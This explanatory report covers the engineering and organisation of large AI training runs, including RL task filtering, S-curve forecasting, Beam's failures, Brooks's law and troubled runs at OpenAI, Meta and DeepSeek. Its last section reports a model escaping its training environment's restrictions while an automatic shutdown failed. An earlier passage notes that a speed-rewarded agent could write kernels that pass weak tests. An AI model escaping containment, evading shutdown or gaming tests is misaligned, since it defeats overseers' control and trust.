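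Graders can also reject correct answers. A test may require a detail that the task never mentioned, or the sandbox may lack a website that the model needs. If all rollouts of a task fail, the task may be too hard or broken, and the company can't tell which from the score alone. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It kept a command-line task only if the reference solution passed all five times and an empty solution failed all five times.

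Sound tasks waste compute too if they are much too hard or too easy. With a success rate of $p$ and groups of $G$ rollouts, the chance that a group teaches the model nothing is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When a model attempts a task 16 times, the chance that all 16 attempts get the same result is 85% if the model succeeds 1% of the time, 44% if it succeeds 95% of the time, and almost zero if it succeeds half the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any task that the model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the estimated ceiling on performance.

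### When rollouts become too similar

Reinforcement learning favours whatever already works, so a model may settle on one approach and stop trying others. If that approach fails on a task, all the rollouts in a group tend to fail, and the group gives no training signal.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after 200 steps of training on mathematics. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may already have been able to use some of these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

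They also compared how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it solves it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training usually raised the single-attempt rate and lowered the 1,024-attempt rate, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the usual effect on one coding benchmark. The risk of losing variety therefore depends on the tasks and the model, and a company that tracks only single-attempt scores will miss the loss.

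Beam showed no general collapse. Over the run, the tokens in its reasoning became slightly less predictable, while those in its final answers became much more predictable. Reflection also trained on only part of the task mix for long stretches, and skills in the omitted areas held up. Cheng and colleagues found losses of skill outside the training area, but their models were much smaller and their runs far shorter.

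### Forecasting a large run from a small one

Pretraining teams can forecast the loss of a large run from a scaling ladder. Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning similarly predictable, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a fixed model and dataset, they described the success rate $R$ after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

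$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The table uses two invented recipes to show why small tests can mislead. Both start at a success rate of 20% and have $B = 1.5$. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach its halfway point.

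| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 26% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 44% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

A company that stopped testing at 4,000 GPU-hours and compared only the scores would choose X. No amount of extra compute would get X to 57%, so a single compute multiplier can't describe the mistake.

Khatri and colleagues found that small batches and short limits on rollout length looked better early on but later did worse than larger batches and longer limits. Most other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

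Some recipes also broke down before they reached a ceiling. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a 3,000 GPU-hour test would have missed the problem. At that point, the system was cutting off more than 10% of rollouts for being too long.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In the main test, they fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was a 64.5% success rate, and the run closely followed the forecast. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, would have predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. The S-curve also forecast the results of a larger mixture-of-experts model well, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Repeated runs suggested that the ceiling estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

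These are forecasts of the second half of a run from its first half. They help in deciding whether to continue a run, but are much less ambitious than Marin's forecast of a pretraining run from far smaller ones. Khatri and colleagues also measured success on problems similar to the training data, and their largest run used about one-seventieth as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

Later work gives the method mixed support. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-curve and a straight line (in the logarithm of compute) to 200 training steps, then trained for 150 more. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were unreliable for coding and planning. The straight line was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics, while the S-curve was more accurate for the model also trained on code.

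*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably estimate a run's performance ceiling until the run gets close to it, which most runs never do. But the paper also found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, which could help a company choose between pretrained models before it commits to a long run.

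*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared forecasts from small experiments with the results of larger ones, and argues that no scaling law holds for every kind of task. A company that adds new types of task therefore can't assume its old scaling curve still applies. Reflection changed its mix of tasks five times during Beam's run.

### Beam's four weeks

Beam's total of more than 100 million rollouts includes preliminary tests and a later stage that merged two specialised models. The twelve production jobs accounted for more than 80 million of these. Reflection recorded 99 failures in the large run, or about one every seven hours. Automatic systems resolved 89 of them. Of the other ten, two needed manual repair after the automatic attempt failed, seven were being repaired automatically when the attempt was interrupted, and one has unclear records.

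The trainer had about 18% of the GPUs at full size and about 16% of the failures, so faults per GPU were about as common there as elsewhere. They did far more harm, however, because a trainer failure stopped the whole job. This happened only about once every 42 hours, compared with every 4.7 hours in pretraining, where all the GPUs had to work in step.

Most of the other faults hit inference servers, which don't depend on one another's results. When a server failed, the scheduler replaced it or moved its group of servers to healthy machines, and the rest of the cluster kept running. If a group of 64 GPUs is down for an hour, the company loses 64 GPU-hours plus the unfinished rollouts, whereas an average interruption in Beam's pretraining wasted about 8,000 GPU-hours.

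Interrupted rollouts had to start again from the beginning, which could waste hours of computation. Finished rollouts could also be lost if the server storing them failed, so Reflection copied some to the trainer early. In one case, several racks failed at once and a batch lost about 7% of its task groups.

Reflection saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a trainer failure erased at most two steps of training. The job might also have to discard and regenerate rollouts produced after the checkpoint. In one restart that Reflection timed, loading the checkpoint took only 12% of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

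Reflection doesn't report goodput for the reinforcement learning run, and its count of successful repairs doesn't measure how much work was lost. Goodput would also leave out some of the waste, since inference servers can be busy generating rollouts that the trainer later discards or can't learn from.

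## Rapid hiring and the organisation of a run

Many errors in a training run start with a person's mistake. Hugging Face's engineers gave two GPUs the same random seed, and Marin's team let benchmark questions into its training text. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Tülu 3, says one reason high-priority projects fail is that the training organisation has grown too much.

A new engineer can read the code but may not know which alarms are usually harmless or why a setting has an odd value. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the recorded conversation between OpenAI staff, quotes one of them comparing judging a run's health to "reading tea leaves". People learn this mostly from experienced colleagues, who are often the hardest to spare from a run. Lambert thinks it is partly inevitable that the best employees hold so much of the know-how, but thinks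 it is worth counteracting.

As an organisation grows, more teams also want a change in the next run. Lambert warns against forcing in a contribution from each person, and against leaders who insist on a technical choice that experiments don't support. Each addition can interact badly with the others, and with more teams it is less clear who should notice the problem. Nobody could find the cause of Solar Open's slow data loading from the training logs alone or the storage measurements alone, so a team responsible for only one of them could not have diagnosed it.

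### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who teach them, and a larger team has to spend more time coordinating. If everyone on a team of $n$ people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is

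$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A team of 20 has 190 pairs of people, and a team of 200 has 19,900. If each pair needed to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person on the small team would spend just under five hours a week in conversation. Each person on the large team would spend nearly 50 hours, which leaves no time for other work.

Time spent teaching new hires can matter just as much over a few months. Suppose a team of 20 hires another 20, who produce nothing useful for three months and each take up a quarter of one colleague's time. The team's output drops from 20 to 15 for those three months, then rises to 40. The team needs about three more weeks to make up the lost work, even if coordinating the extra people takes no time. Pretraining at the frontier probably lasts two to five months, so people hired to rescue a run may only start to help when it is nearly over.

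Brooks made an exception for work that people can divide without having to communicate. Twenty teams of ten have 900 internal pairs, and if only the team leaders talk across teams, they add another 190. The total of 1,090 is about a twentieth of the 19,900 pairs in a single group of 200.

Lambert applies the same distinction to AI companies. They can easily add people to collect data, write evaluations or make product decisions, but he thinks they can't scale up the group that makes the final decisions about a pretraining run's architecture and data. He therefore recommends keeping the core modelling team small as the company grows, preferably in one room, and adding separate teams only for work that doesn't have to be designed together. He wouldn't separate the engineers who build the tools from the researchers, because the tools have to suit the next model.

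Post-training is easier to divide among teams. Reflection trained one version of Beam for safety and another for coding and other tasks, each with its own data and reinforcement learning, then trained a final model to imitate both. This approach can let two teams work for weeks without waiting for each other, though Reflection doesn't give that as its reason for using it.

The final step still combines the teams' work by merging their models. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% during the safety model's reinforcement learning and fell by 4.4% during the merger. Compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5% during the reinforcement learning and rose by 9.9% during the merger. A safety team that tested only its own model would have overestimated how often the final model refused harmful requests and underestimated how often it complied with harmless ones.

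### What headcounts can and can't prove

AI companies have grown fast. The Information reported early growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently in 2023. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to expand from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). Reuters could not verify the plan. If nobody leaves, the share of newcomers at the end of each period is the increase in headcount divided by the final headcount, and departures make that share higher.

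| Company and period | Employees at start | Employees at end | Minimum share of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, within one year | 85 | 300 | 72% |
| OpenAI, from February of the same year | 375 | 770 | 51% |
| OpenAI, planned, March to end of 2026 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 44% |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). So at least 94% of them joined after the company reached 300 employees.

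These figures cover whole companies, and many of the new employees work in sales or on products. If companies follow Lambert's advice, the core training team may hardly have grown. The headcounts show that newcomers are common at these companies, but not that they work on the largest runs.

Deciphr AI's notes on an OpenAI conversation quote a statement that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, though coverage of the conversation is inconsistent about which model this meant. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports, citing Business Insider, that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, estimated that retraining GPT-4 would now take only five to ten people. As an example, he said that GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 programme, had needed far fewer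 people.

Paino was comparing a first attempt with a repeat, for which the code already existed, so his comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had too many people. Daniel Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, added that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier. Lambert makes a similar comparison from his own work on Tülu 3, which had more than 20 authors. He says two to four focused engineers could now apply the same methods, and estimates that new work takes ten times the resources of repeating work that others have documented well.

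These statements support the argument's claim that know-how greatly reduces the number of people a run needs, but they don't establish that newcomers cause errors.

Lambert's essay addresses that more directly but is weak evidence. It seems to date from early 2025. Lambert relies on off-the-record conversations and doesn't name a run that failed because its team was too large. He also judges some companies' culture to be healthy partly because they often release good models, so it is hard to use those companies as evidence that a healthy culture produces good models.

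No study isolates hiring as a cause of failed or inefficient runs. Companies expand their staff and their clusters at the same time, so a team with many new employees is often also using new chips and less-tested software to train a larger model. If the run goes badly, any of these could be the cause. ByteDance counted the incidents caused by staff changing the code or data, but did not publish separate counts for new and experienced employees.

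A company could investigate this with its own records by comparing how often accepted changes from newer and longer-serving staff turn out to be faulty, adjusting for the difficulty of each change. This comparison would still miss the errors that experienced staff make because they are busy teaching.

Having too few people can also be a problem. Marin's team worked mostly on other projects during its 32-billion-parameter run, and its data mistakes wasted far more compute than its loss spikes did. More staff might have caught the benchmark questions earlier. Having someone with enough experience and time to check each part of the run probably matters most. Fast hiring can make that easier or harder.

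### How Reflection organised Beam's launches

Reflection managed a training launch like a software release. Each launch had one owner, and the company appointed "rev captains" to organise the work in each main area. A captain tracked proposed changes, coordinated the criteria for accepting them, ran the final checks and started the job. This process should catch a change that everybody assumes somebody else has tested, or two changes that nobody has tested together. It works only if the captain can turn down late requests, including those from senior colleagues.

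Reflection then copied the code to a release branch, a separate version meant to stay unchanged during the run. It packaged this version with its supporting software and used the package for every launch, relaunch and debugging session. If each of Beam's 103 restarts had loaded the company's latest code, an engineer working on a different project could have changed Beam's training without knowing it. An unexplained rise in the loss would then have had many more possible causes.

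In practice, Reflection made exceptions to the freeze. The fix for Beam's expiring credentials missed the deadline for the release branch, so engineers added it during the run. They held other infrastructure fixes until the relaunch before the last fifth of the steps. The rise in goodput after the relaunch added 4.6 hours of useful training a day, or about 28,000 GPU-hours across the cluster. If the fixes caused the whole improvement, each day they waited after they were all finished wasted that much compute. A strict freeze therefore makes more sense for code that affects what the model learns than for code that detects a broken server.

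Before committing the whole cluster, Reflection rehearsed the launch on fewer chips with the release package and the final settings. It compared the loss, the time per step and the peak memory use with its estimates. A mistyped learning rate should affect the loss, and forgetting to switch on a fast program should make each step take longer. An hour of testing on a twentieth of Beam's chips uses about 300 GPU-hours, compared with 6,144 for an hour of failed starts on all of them.

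This kind of rehearsal would have missed Solar Open's storage problem. It could also have missed SmolLM3's seed bug, because estimates based on Hugging Face's earlier experiments would have contained the same fault.

Two people were on call at any time during the run, in 24-hour shifts with a meeting at each handover. They got an alert if a job failed and did not recover automatically within the expected time, or if the loss or gradient moved far from its average over the preceding steps. These alerts catch stalled jobs and loss spikes quickly, and one person can look for the cause while the other gets the job running again. But a loss that is slightly too high from the first step never moves far from its recent average, so only a comparison with the forecast from smaller models could reveal it.

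The person on call recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the remedy. Pretraining had about five interruptions a day, and over three weeks of rotating shifts no one person could have dealt with them all. With the logbook, an engineer could find out in a minute that the same fault had stopped the job two days earlier, and how a colleague had fixed it. A server that keeps failing is also easier to spot in a shared record than from one person's memory. The logbook also puts some of the experienced engineers' knowledge into writing, which is useful in a fast-growing company.

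Reflection credits its process, along with the model's design and the code, for Beam's stable training. It did not count the errors that each procedure caught, so the main reasons to use the procedures are that they take little effort and would have prevented known errors.

Lambert also advises teams to expect some runs to fail and not to overreact along the way, which is harder to put into a procedure. OpenAI seems to take a similar view. Its staff said that they almost always launch with unresolved issues, because waiting to fix them all would delay the run unreasonably. A checklist therefore has to separate faults that must stop a launch, such as a wrong random seed, from those that engineers can repair later, such as a slow restart.

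### Whether AI agents can take over from scarce experts

AI agents that write and debug training code could make a company less dependent on a few experienced engineers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the company's core business plan. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The filing is good evidence of Anthropic's aims, but it doesn't measure how well agents can look after a large run.

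Some of the work doesn't need an agent. When a GPU link fails, other machines may produce thousands of error messages, and an engineer has to work out which came first. NVIDIA (2026) has released a rule-based tool for this. It collects the logs and measurements for one job, picks out the significant events, and uses their timing and known relationships to separate the original fault from its consequences. In NVIDIA's example, the tool traces a job's failure to a bad connection on one server and classes the communication errors on other chips as symptoms. NVIDIA uses it on millions of jobs a week, across hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

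Fixed rules can recognise only the patterns that somebody has written into them. The torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5's run was harder to diagnose because it caused several symptoms that seemed unrelated. OpenAI's staff voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. An engineer eventually found the bug by reading the code and noticing a path that most users never reach but OpenAI's run did. AI agents could be particularly useful for this, since a company can have many of them read unlikely parts of the code at once. Experience was a poor guide in this case, so an agent without it might not have been at much of a disadvantage.

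Kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a chip, are the most disputed case. One view is that AI should soon write them better than people do, because a computer can measure how fast a kernel runs, which gives reinforcement learning a clear score to improve. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* relies heavily on one unnamed person, who doubted in May 2026 that AI would fully automate this work anytime soon. He argued that NVIDIA has the best kernel engineers in the world, and that even they took a long time to optimise their code for the Blackwell chips.

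A reader replied that NVIDIA's engineers probably did most of that work by hand, before they had access to frontier AI, so their slow progress is weak evidence of how long people will keep the job. The reply is convincing on this point, because a task that takes experts a long time isn't necessarily hard for a system that can try thousands of versions and measure each one. It removes an argument against automation, but it isn't evidence that agents can already do the work.

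A kernel has to be correct as well as fast, for every shape and range of numbers that the model will use. Even the expert-written FlashAttention-4 did not meet that requirement at Reflection. An agent rewarded for speed could produce a kernel that passes weak tests and adds a small bias to a months-long run. A company that relies on agents for kernels therefore needs very good reference tests, and somebody to decide what they should cover. Agents can help write the tests, but if they misunderstand the operation in the same way in both the kernel and its test, the faulty kernel will pass.

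Even if the code were perfect, someone would still have to decide which changes go into the run. Agents make it easy to propose improvements, but the number of possible interactions between changes grows in the same way as the number of pairs in a team. Agents could also run many of the small experiments that show which changes to keep. Those experiments need chips, though, and Lambert names compute, ahead of people, as the biggest bottleneck in projects like Tülu 3.

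## What is known about troubled runs at the leading companies

Reflection and Marin published detailed records of their training runs. The companies with the largest clusters rarely publish such records, so most of what is known about their troubled runs comes from launch interviews, one recorded staff conversation and newspaper reports based on accounts from unnamed employees.

### GPT-4.5's plan and its slow start

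OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before releasing it in February 2025, because it knew a large new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the staff conversation, the aim was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. The name fits that aim, since a staff member says in Lockwood's extracts from the same conversation that a whole version number stands for a hundredfold step, so half a number stands for a tenfold one.

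*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, according to two former employees, OpenAI had meant the model, known internally as Orion, to be GPT-5, but it never showed a large enough improvement across the board. The staff in the recorded conversation described a smaller goal, but they were speaking after the release, when that goal was more comfortable to remember. The disagreement matters because a model can be "too weak" only in comparison with what the company planned.

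OpenAI began preparing a year before training with several very large trial runs, and the model and system designers worked closely together for six to nine months before the launch. No single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI spread the run over several. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that the software used for GPT-4 could not have done this, and that the staff could barely keep up with the new software. He wanted much better fault tolerance before scaling up tenfold again.

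The run started with known problems, as OpenAI's runs usually do. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, and they became much rarer as engineers learned how it behaved. OpenAI also had to find the torch.sum bug during the run. Training sped up a great deal once the team had fixed a few of the problems. One staff member recalled watching the estimated time to completion on a status tracker fall from "let's say, two years" to something tangible.

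That remark gives a rough idea of how slow the start was. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run took 90 to 165 days. If the tracker divided the remaining work by the current speed, a two-year forecast means the run began at 12% to 23% of its average speed. OpenAI has not said how long the slow period lasted, and "two years" may be a loose recollection. Still, a company has little reason to invent a slow start, so the remark is good evidence that at least the early part of the run was inefficient.

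### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented the model as a research preview and the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Its staff later said the model was better received than they had expected. Kahn reports that it clearly beat GPT-4o at general knowledge but that many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than models trained to reason step by step, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

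GPT-4.5 was also expensive for developers, who paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer interface, and did so in July. Lockwood writes that the public could no longer use it after that, though subscribers to the most expensive version of ChatGPT kept access.

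One view is that OpenAI botched the GPT-4.5 run. SemiAnalysis has called the model a failure more than once. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested experimental versions of the model on its private code, which was supposed to be absent from the training data. The results suggested that the model was getting better with unfamiliar material. Partway through the run, OpenAI found that employees had copied some of that code from public sources, so the model had simply memorised it.

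If two designs are equally good but one memorises more, that one scores higher on the contaminated test, and the company could then build the full-size model around it. OpenAI's staff described this danger in the recorded conversation, but they said the private code was still their best test. OpenAI may have removed the copied parts by then, or the problem may have been smaller than SemiAnalysis heard. SemiAnalysis doesn't name its source or estimate the harm.

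Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, maintained that GPT-4.5 performed as the company had projected from all its earlier models, and that added compute was bringing the same returns as before. He was speaking to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, on the day the model launched. Asked about reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the run several times, he said it does this with all its large models to diagnose problems and make changes.

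Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI has published neither the forecast nor the final loss. But even if he was right, the run may have wasted a lot of compute. A scaling curve predicts a model's loss from the amount of arithmetic used to train it. It doesn't account for time when chips sit idle or run slowly, so a run can match its forecast exactly and still take far longer than planned. Chen's account and the story of the two-year forecast can therefore both be true.

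A model can also reach its predicted loss and still be a poor product. Lockwood estimates from the price that one copy of GPT-4.5 may have needed about 120 GPUs, assuming that GPT-4o fit on an eight-GPU server and that OpenAI made the same profit margin on both. This is a rough guess, but other evidence supports the general point that GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI said at launch that the model might be too expensive to offer to developers in the long term, and it made most customers wait a week for access because it was short of computing capacity.

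The high cost of running GPT-4.5 would also have made reinforcement learning difficult, because the model has to be run to generate rollouts. Generating rollouts took about 80% of the hardware in Beam's reinforcement learning run. Outside experts quoted by Kahn put GPT-4.5 at 4 to 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill seven or eight servers of eight H100s, which would have to exchange data over the slower network between them. A single rack of 72 GB300s could hold the parameters four times over, but no company had completed a large training run even on the earlier GB200 racks by August 2025.

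OpenAI could meanwhile make progress more cheaply by applying reinforcement learning to smaller models, and customers compared GPT-4.5 with the results. This comparison explains much of the disappointment without assuming a hidden error. Chen described the model's broad knowledge as something that OpenAI's future reasoning models could build on.

The staff also said that a limited supply of good data had begun to hold the model back in some areas. When good data is scarce, extra compute improves a model less than it would with plenty of new text, however well the run goes.

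GPT-4.5 is a poor test of the value of size, because it had no reasoning training and competed against models that had it. It is therefore weak evidence for Lockwood's broader conclusion that enormous models are not worth the effort.

Most likely, the run was inefficient, at least early on, and produced a model that performed close to its forecast but that OpenAI could not afford to serve widely or train much further. Errors may also have reduced the model's quality somewhat. The public evidence does not rule out a loss equivalent to, say, a fifth of the compute, which would be hard to detect from outside.

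### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth was to be the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models. According to Lockwood's summary of Meta's announcement, it was a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens using 32,000 GPUs. By the $6ND$ rule, this training required at least $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 16 times as much as Beam's pretraining.

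Meta initially planned internally to release Behemoth at a developer conference in April 2025. It then moved the date to June, and in May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay to the autumn or later. According to Capital Brief's summary of that report, engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

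In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that teams stopped testing it after the company set up a new superintelligence lab, according to Analytics India Magazine. Meta did not deny this, and a spokesperson answered only that the company had never released everything it developed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. In August the Times reported that the new lab had abandoned Behemoth and was building another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*.

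If these reports are right, Behemoth is the clearest failed run among the leading companies. The hardware completed the training, but Meta could not use the model as planned. Meta still got some value from the run, because it had used Behemoth's outputs to train two smaller models that it released, Scout and Maverick.

The causes are much less certain than the outcome. In the most detailed account, from SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues blame the design of the attention layers, the routing of tokens to experts, the data and how Meta managed its experiments.

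Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In most layers, Behemoth used chunked attention, which cuts the text into blocks and compares tokens only within a block. Splitting 80,000 tokens into ten blocks reduces the comparisons to a tenth. But in those layers, the last token of a block is compared with almost 8,000 earlier tokens, while the first token of the next block is compared with none. A model that reasons at length will cross many of these boundaries. Other companies use a sliding window, which compares every token with those within the same distance before it, so there is no sudden break.

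Patel and colleagues think that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed the problem. This is plausible because the problem could easily fail to show up in the average loss, the usual measure of a pretraining run. Most tokens are fairly easy to predict from the words just before them, and only a few depend on something thousands of tokens back.

Behemoth also began training with expert-choice routing. Besides leaking information from later words, this method causes a problem when the model is in use, because each expert has far fewer tokens to choose from. An expert might choose from 128,000 tokens at once during training, but the finished model generates one token at a time in each conversation, so with 16 conversations the expert has only 16. Developers therefore usually switch such a model to token-choice routing before training ends.

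Meta switched Behemoth to token choice partway through training, and SemiAnalysis believes that the drop in performance left the model clearly worse than if it had used token choice from the start. SemiAnalysis gives no figures, and nobody outside Meta can check the claim. Measuring the difference would require training a second Behemoth with token choice throughout, or at least a good forecast of how that model would have performed.

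Meta also changed its data during the run, switching from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own software. Its team struggled to clean these pages and remove duplicates because it had never tried its methods at that scale. Meta adopted some design choices without ablations, which are tests that compare models with and without a single change. SemiAnalysis attributes this to competing research groups and to leaders who did not choose between them.

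All four causes are recognisable mistakes, and several match problems that other teams have documented in their own runs. Because the run combined an unusual attention design, a change of routing and a change of data, even Meta's engineers may not know how much each contributed. Weak testing has the best support of the four, because it would explain how the other three got into a full-size run.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

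After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to move from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* attributes this account to the Financial Times.

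SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips* adds, from the same newspaper report, that Ascend chips were less stable than NVIDIA's, with slower connections between them and worse software. These problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

Each of these weaknesses would hurt a large synchronised run more than a small job, so the reported failure is plausible. Immature software crashed Upstage's runs even on new NVIDIA chips, and switching to another manufacturer's chips requires far more new code than moving to a new generation from the same manufacturer.

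The reports leave out the size of the attempted run, how far it got, and whether it was pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also don't show that training a large model on Ascend chips is impossible. DeepSeek was a new customer in a hurry, and it was still working with Huawei to run the finished model on its chips. Running a model is easier than training it because a server failure affects only the requests that server was handling.

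After a failed run, DeepSeek went on to release V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) places it just behind the leading models. DeepSeek said its new software for mixtures of experts supports both manufacturers' chips, but it published code only for NVIDIA's.

### Did OpenAI go 18 months without a successful run?

*TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article about Google's AI chips (Patel, Xie and Nishball, November 2025), says that OpenAI's leading researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run" since GPT-4o in May 2024, counting only runs that produced a new frontier model and were "broadly deployed". People have often repeated this claim in a shorter and harsher form.

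The article does not define "successful" or "full-scale", but the rest of the sentence excludes a finished run if OpenAI never deployed the model broadly or if the model was not at the frontier. GPT-4.5 finished training, but whether it was broadly deployed or at the frontier is debatable. OpenAI sold it to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, but as a research preview, and developers lost access within five months. OpenAI also wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line within hours, as Kahn noticed.

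The claim is defensible as worded, but it becomes misleading when people shorten it to say that OpenAI's pretraining runs have all failed since GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have completed a full-size run because it didn't attempt one. It seems to have chosen a smaller run for GPT-5 because new post-training methods were a better use of its compute.

Patel and colleagues use the claim to argue that pretraining tests hardware severely and that Google's chips had passed this test with Gemini 3. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because Google and OpenAI also differed in their data, their methods and how much they chose to spend on pretraining. The cost of serving GPT-4.5 also had little to do with whether NVIDIA's chips could train it.

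The Information reported at about the same time that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, while Google had made Gemini 3 better by improving its pretraining. This seems to be some independent support for the idea that OpenAI was in difficulty, but "struggled" could mean failed runs, slow runs or disappointing experiments, and the two publications may have spoken to the same people.

The claim is now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users in April 2026 and to developers a day later. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the product of a new pretraining run. SemiAnalysis calls it the first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5 and judges that it put OpenAI back at the frontier. Kan and colleagues mention another OpenAI model, "Garlic", but do not count it, so the number of pretraining runs between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 depends on whether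 Garlic is included.

The size of the new run is less clear. OpenAI and NVIDIA said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GB200s, but Kan and colleagues insist that this refers only to reinforcement learning and that pretraining never reached that scale. OpenAI's statement that it used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far, is ambiguous in the same way. "Training" covers both stages, and the number of GPUs doesn't show how the company divided the compute between them.

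Anthropic's Mythos, another new and larger model of 2026, is a useful comparison for GPT-4.5. Kan and colleagues say Mythos costs five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus. At Opus 4.7's prices, that is about $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with the $150 OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5's output. But they argue that much of the price difference between Mythos and Opus disappears in use, because Mythos needs fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

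So a very large model can succeed despite a high price if it is capable enough to justify it. That weakens the simplest version of the cost explanation for GPT-4.5 and strengthens the one about reinforcement learning. It also counts against Lockwood's view that bigger models had stopped being worthwhile. The newer models don't show whether GPT-4.5's run was sound, and neither does OpenAI's decision to pretrain again instead of adding reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 once it had suitable racks. After more than a year of improvements in methods, a new run could have been the better choice even if the old one had gone perfectly.

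### Runs that OpenAI stopped for safety reasons

A company may also abandon a run for security reasons, even when its speed and loss are good. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around the restrictions on its training environment and an automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI will not resume training that model and plans a new run instead. It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after an earlier security incident, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

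Days after the September pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by staying within its assigned task.

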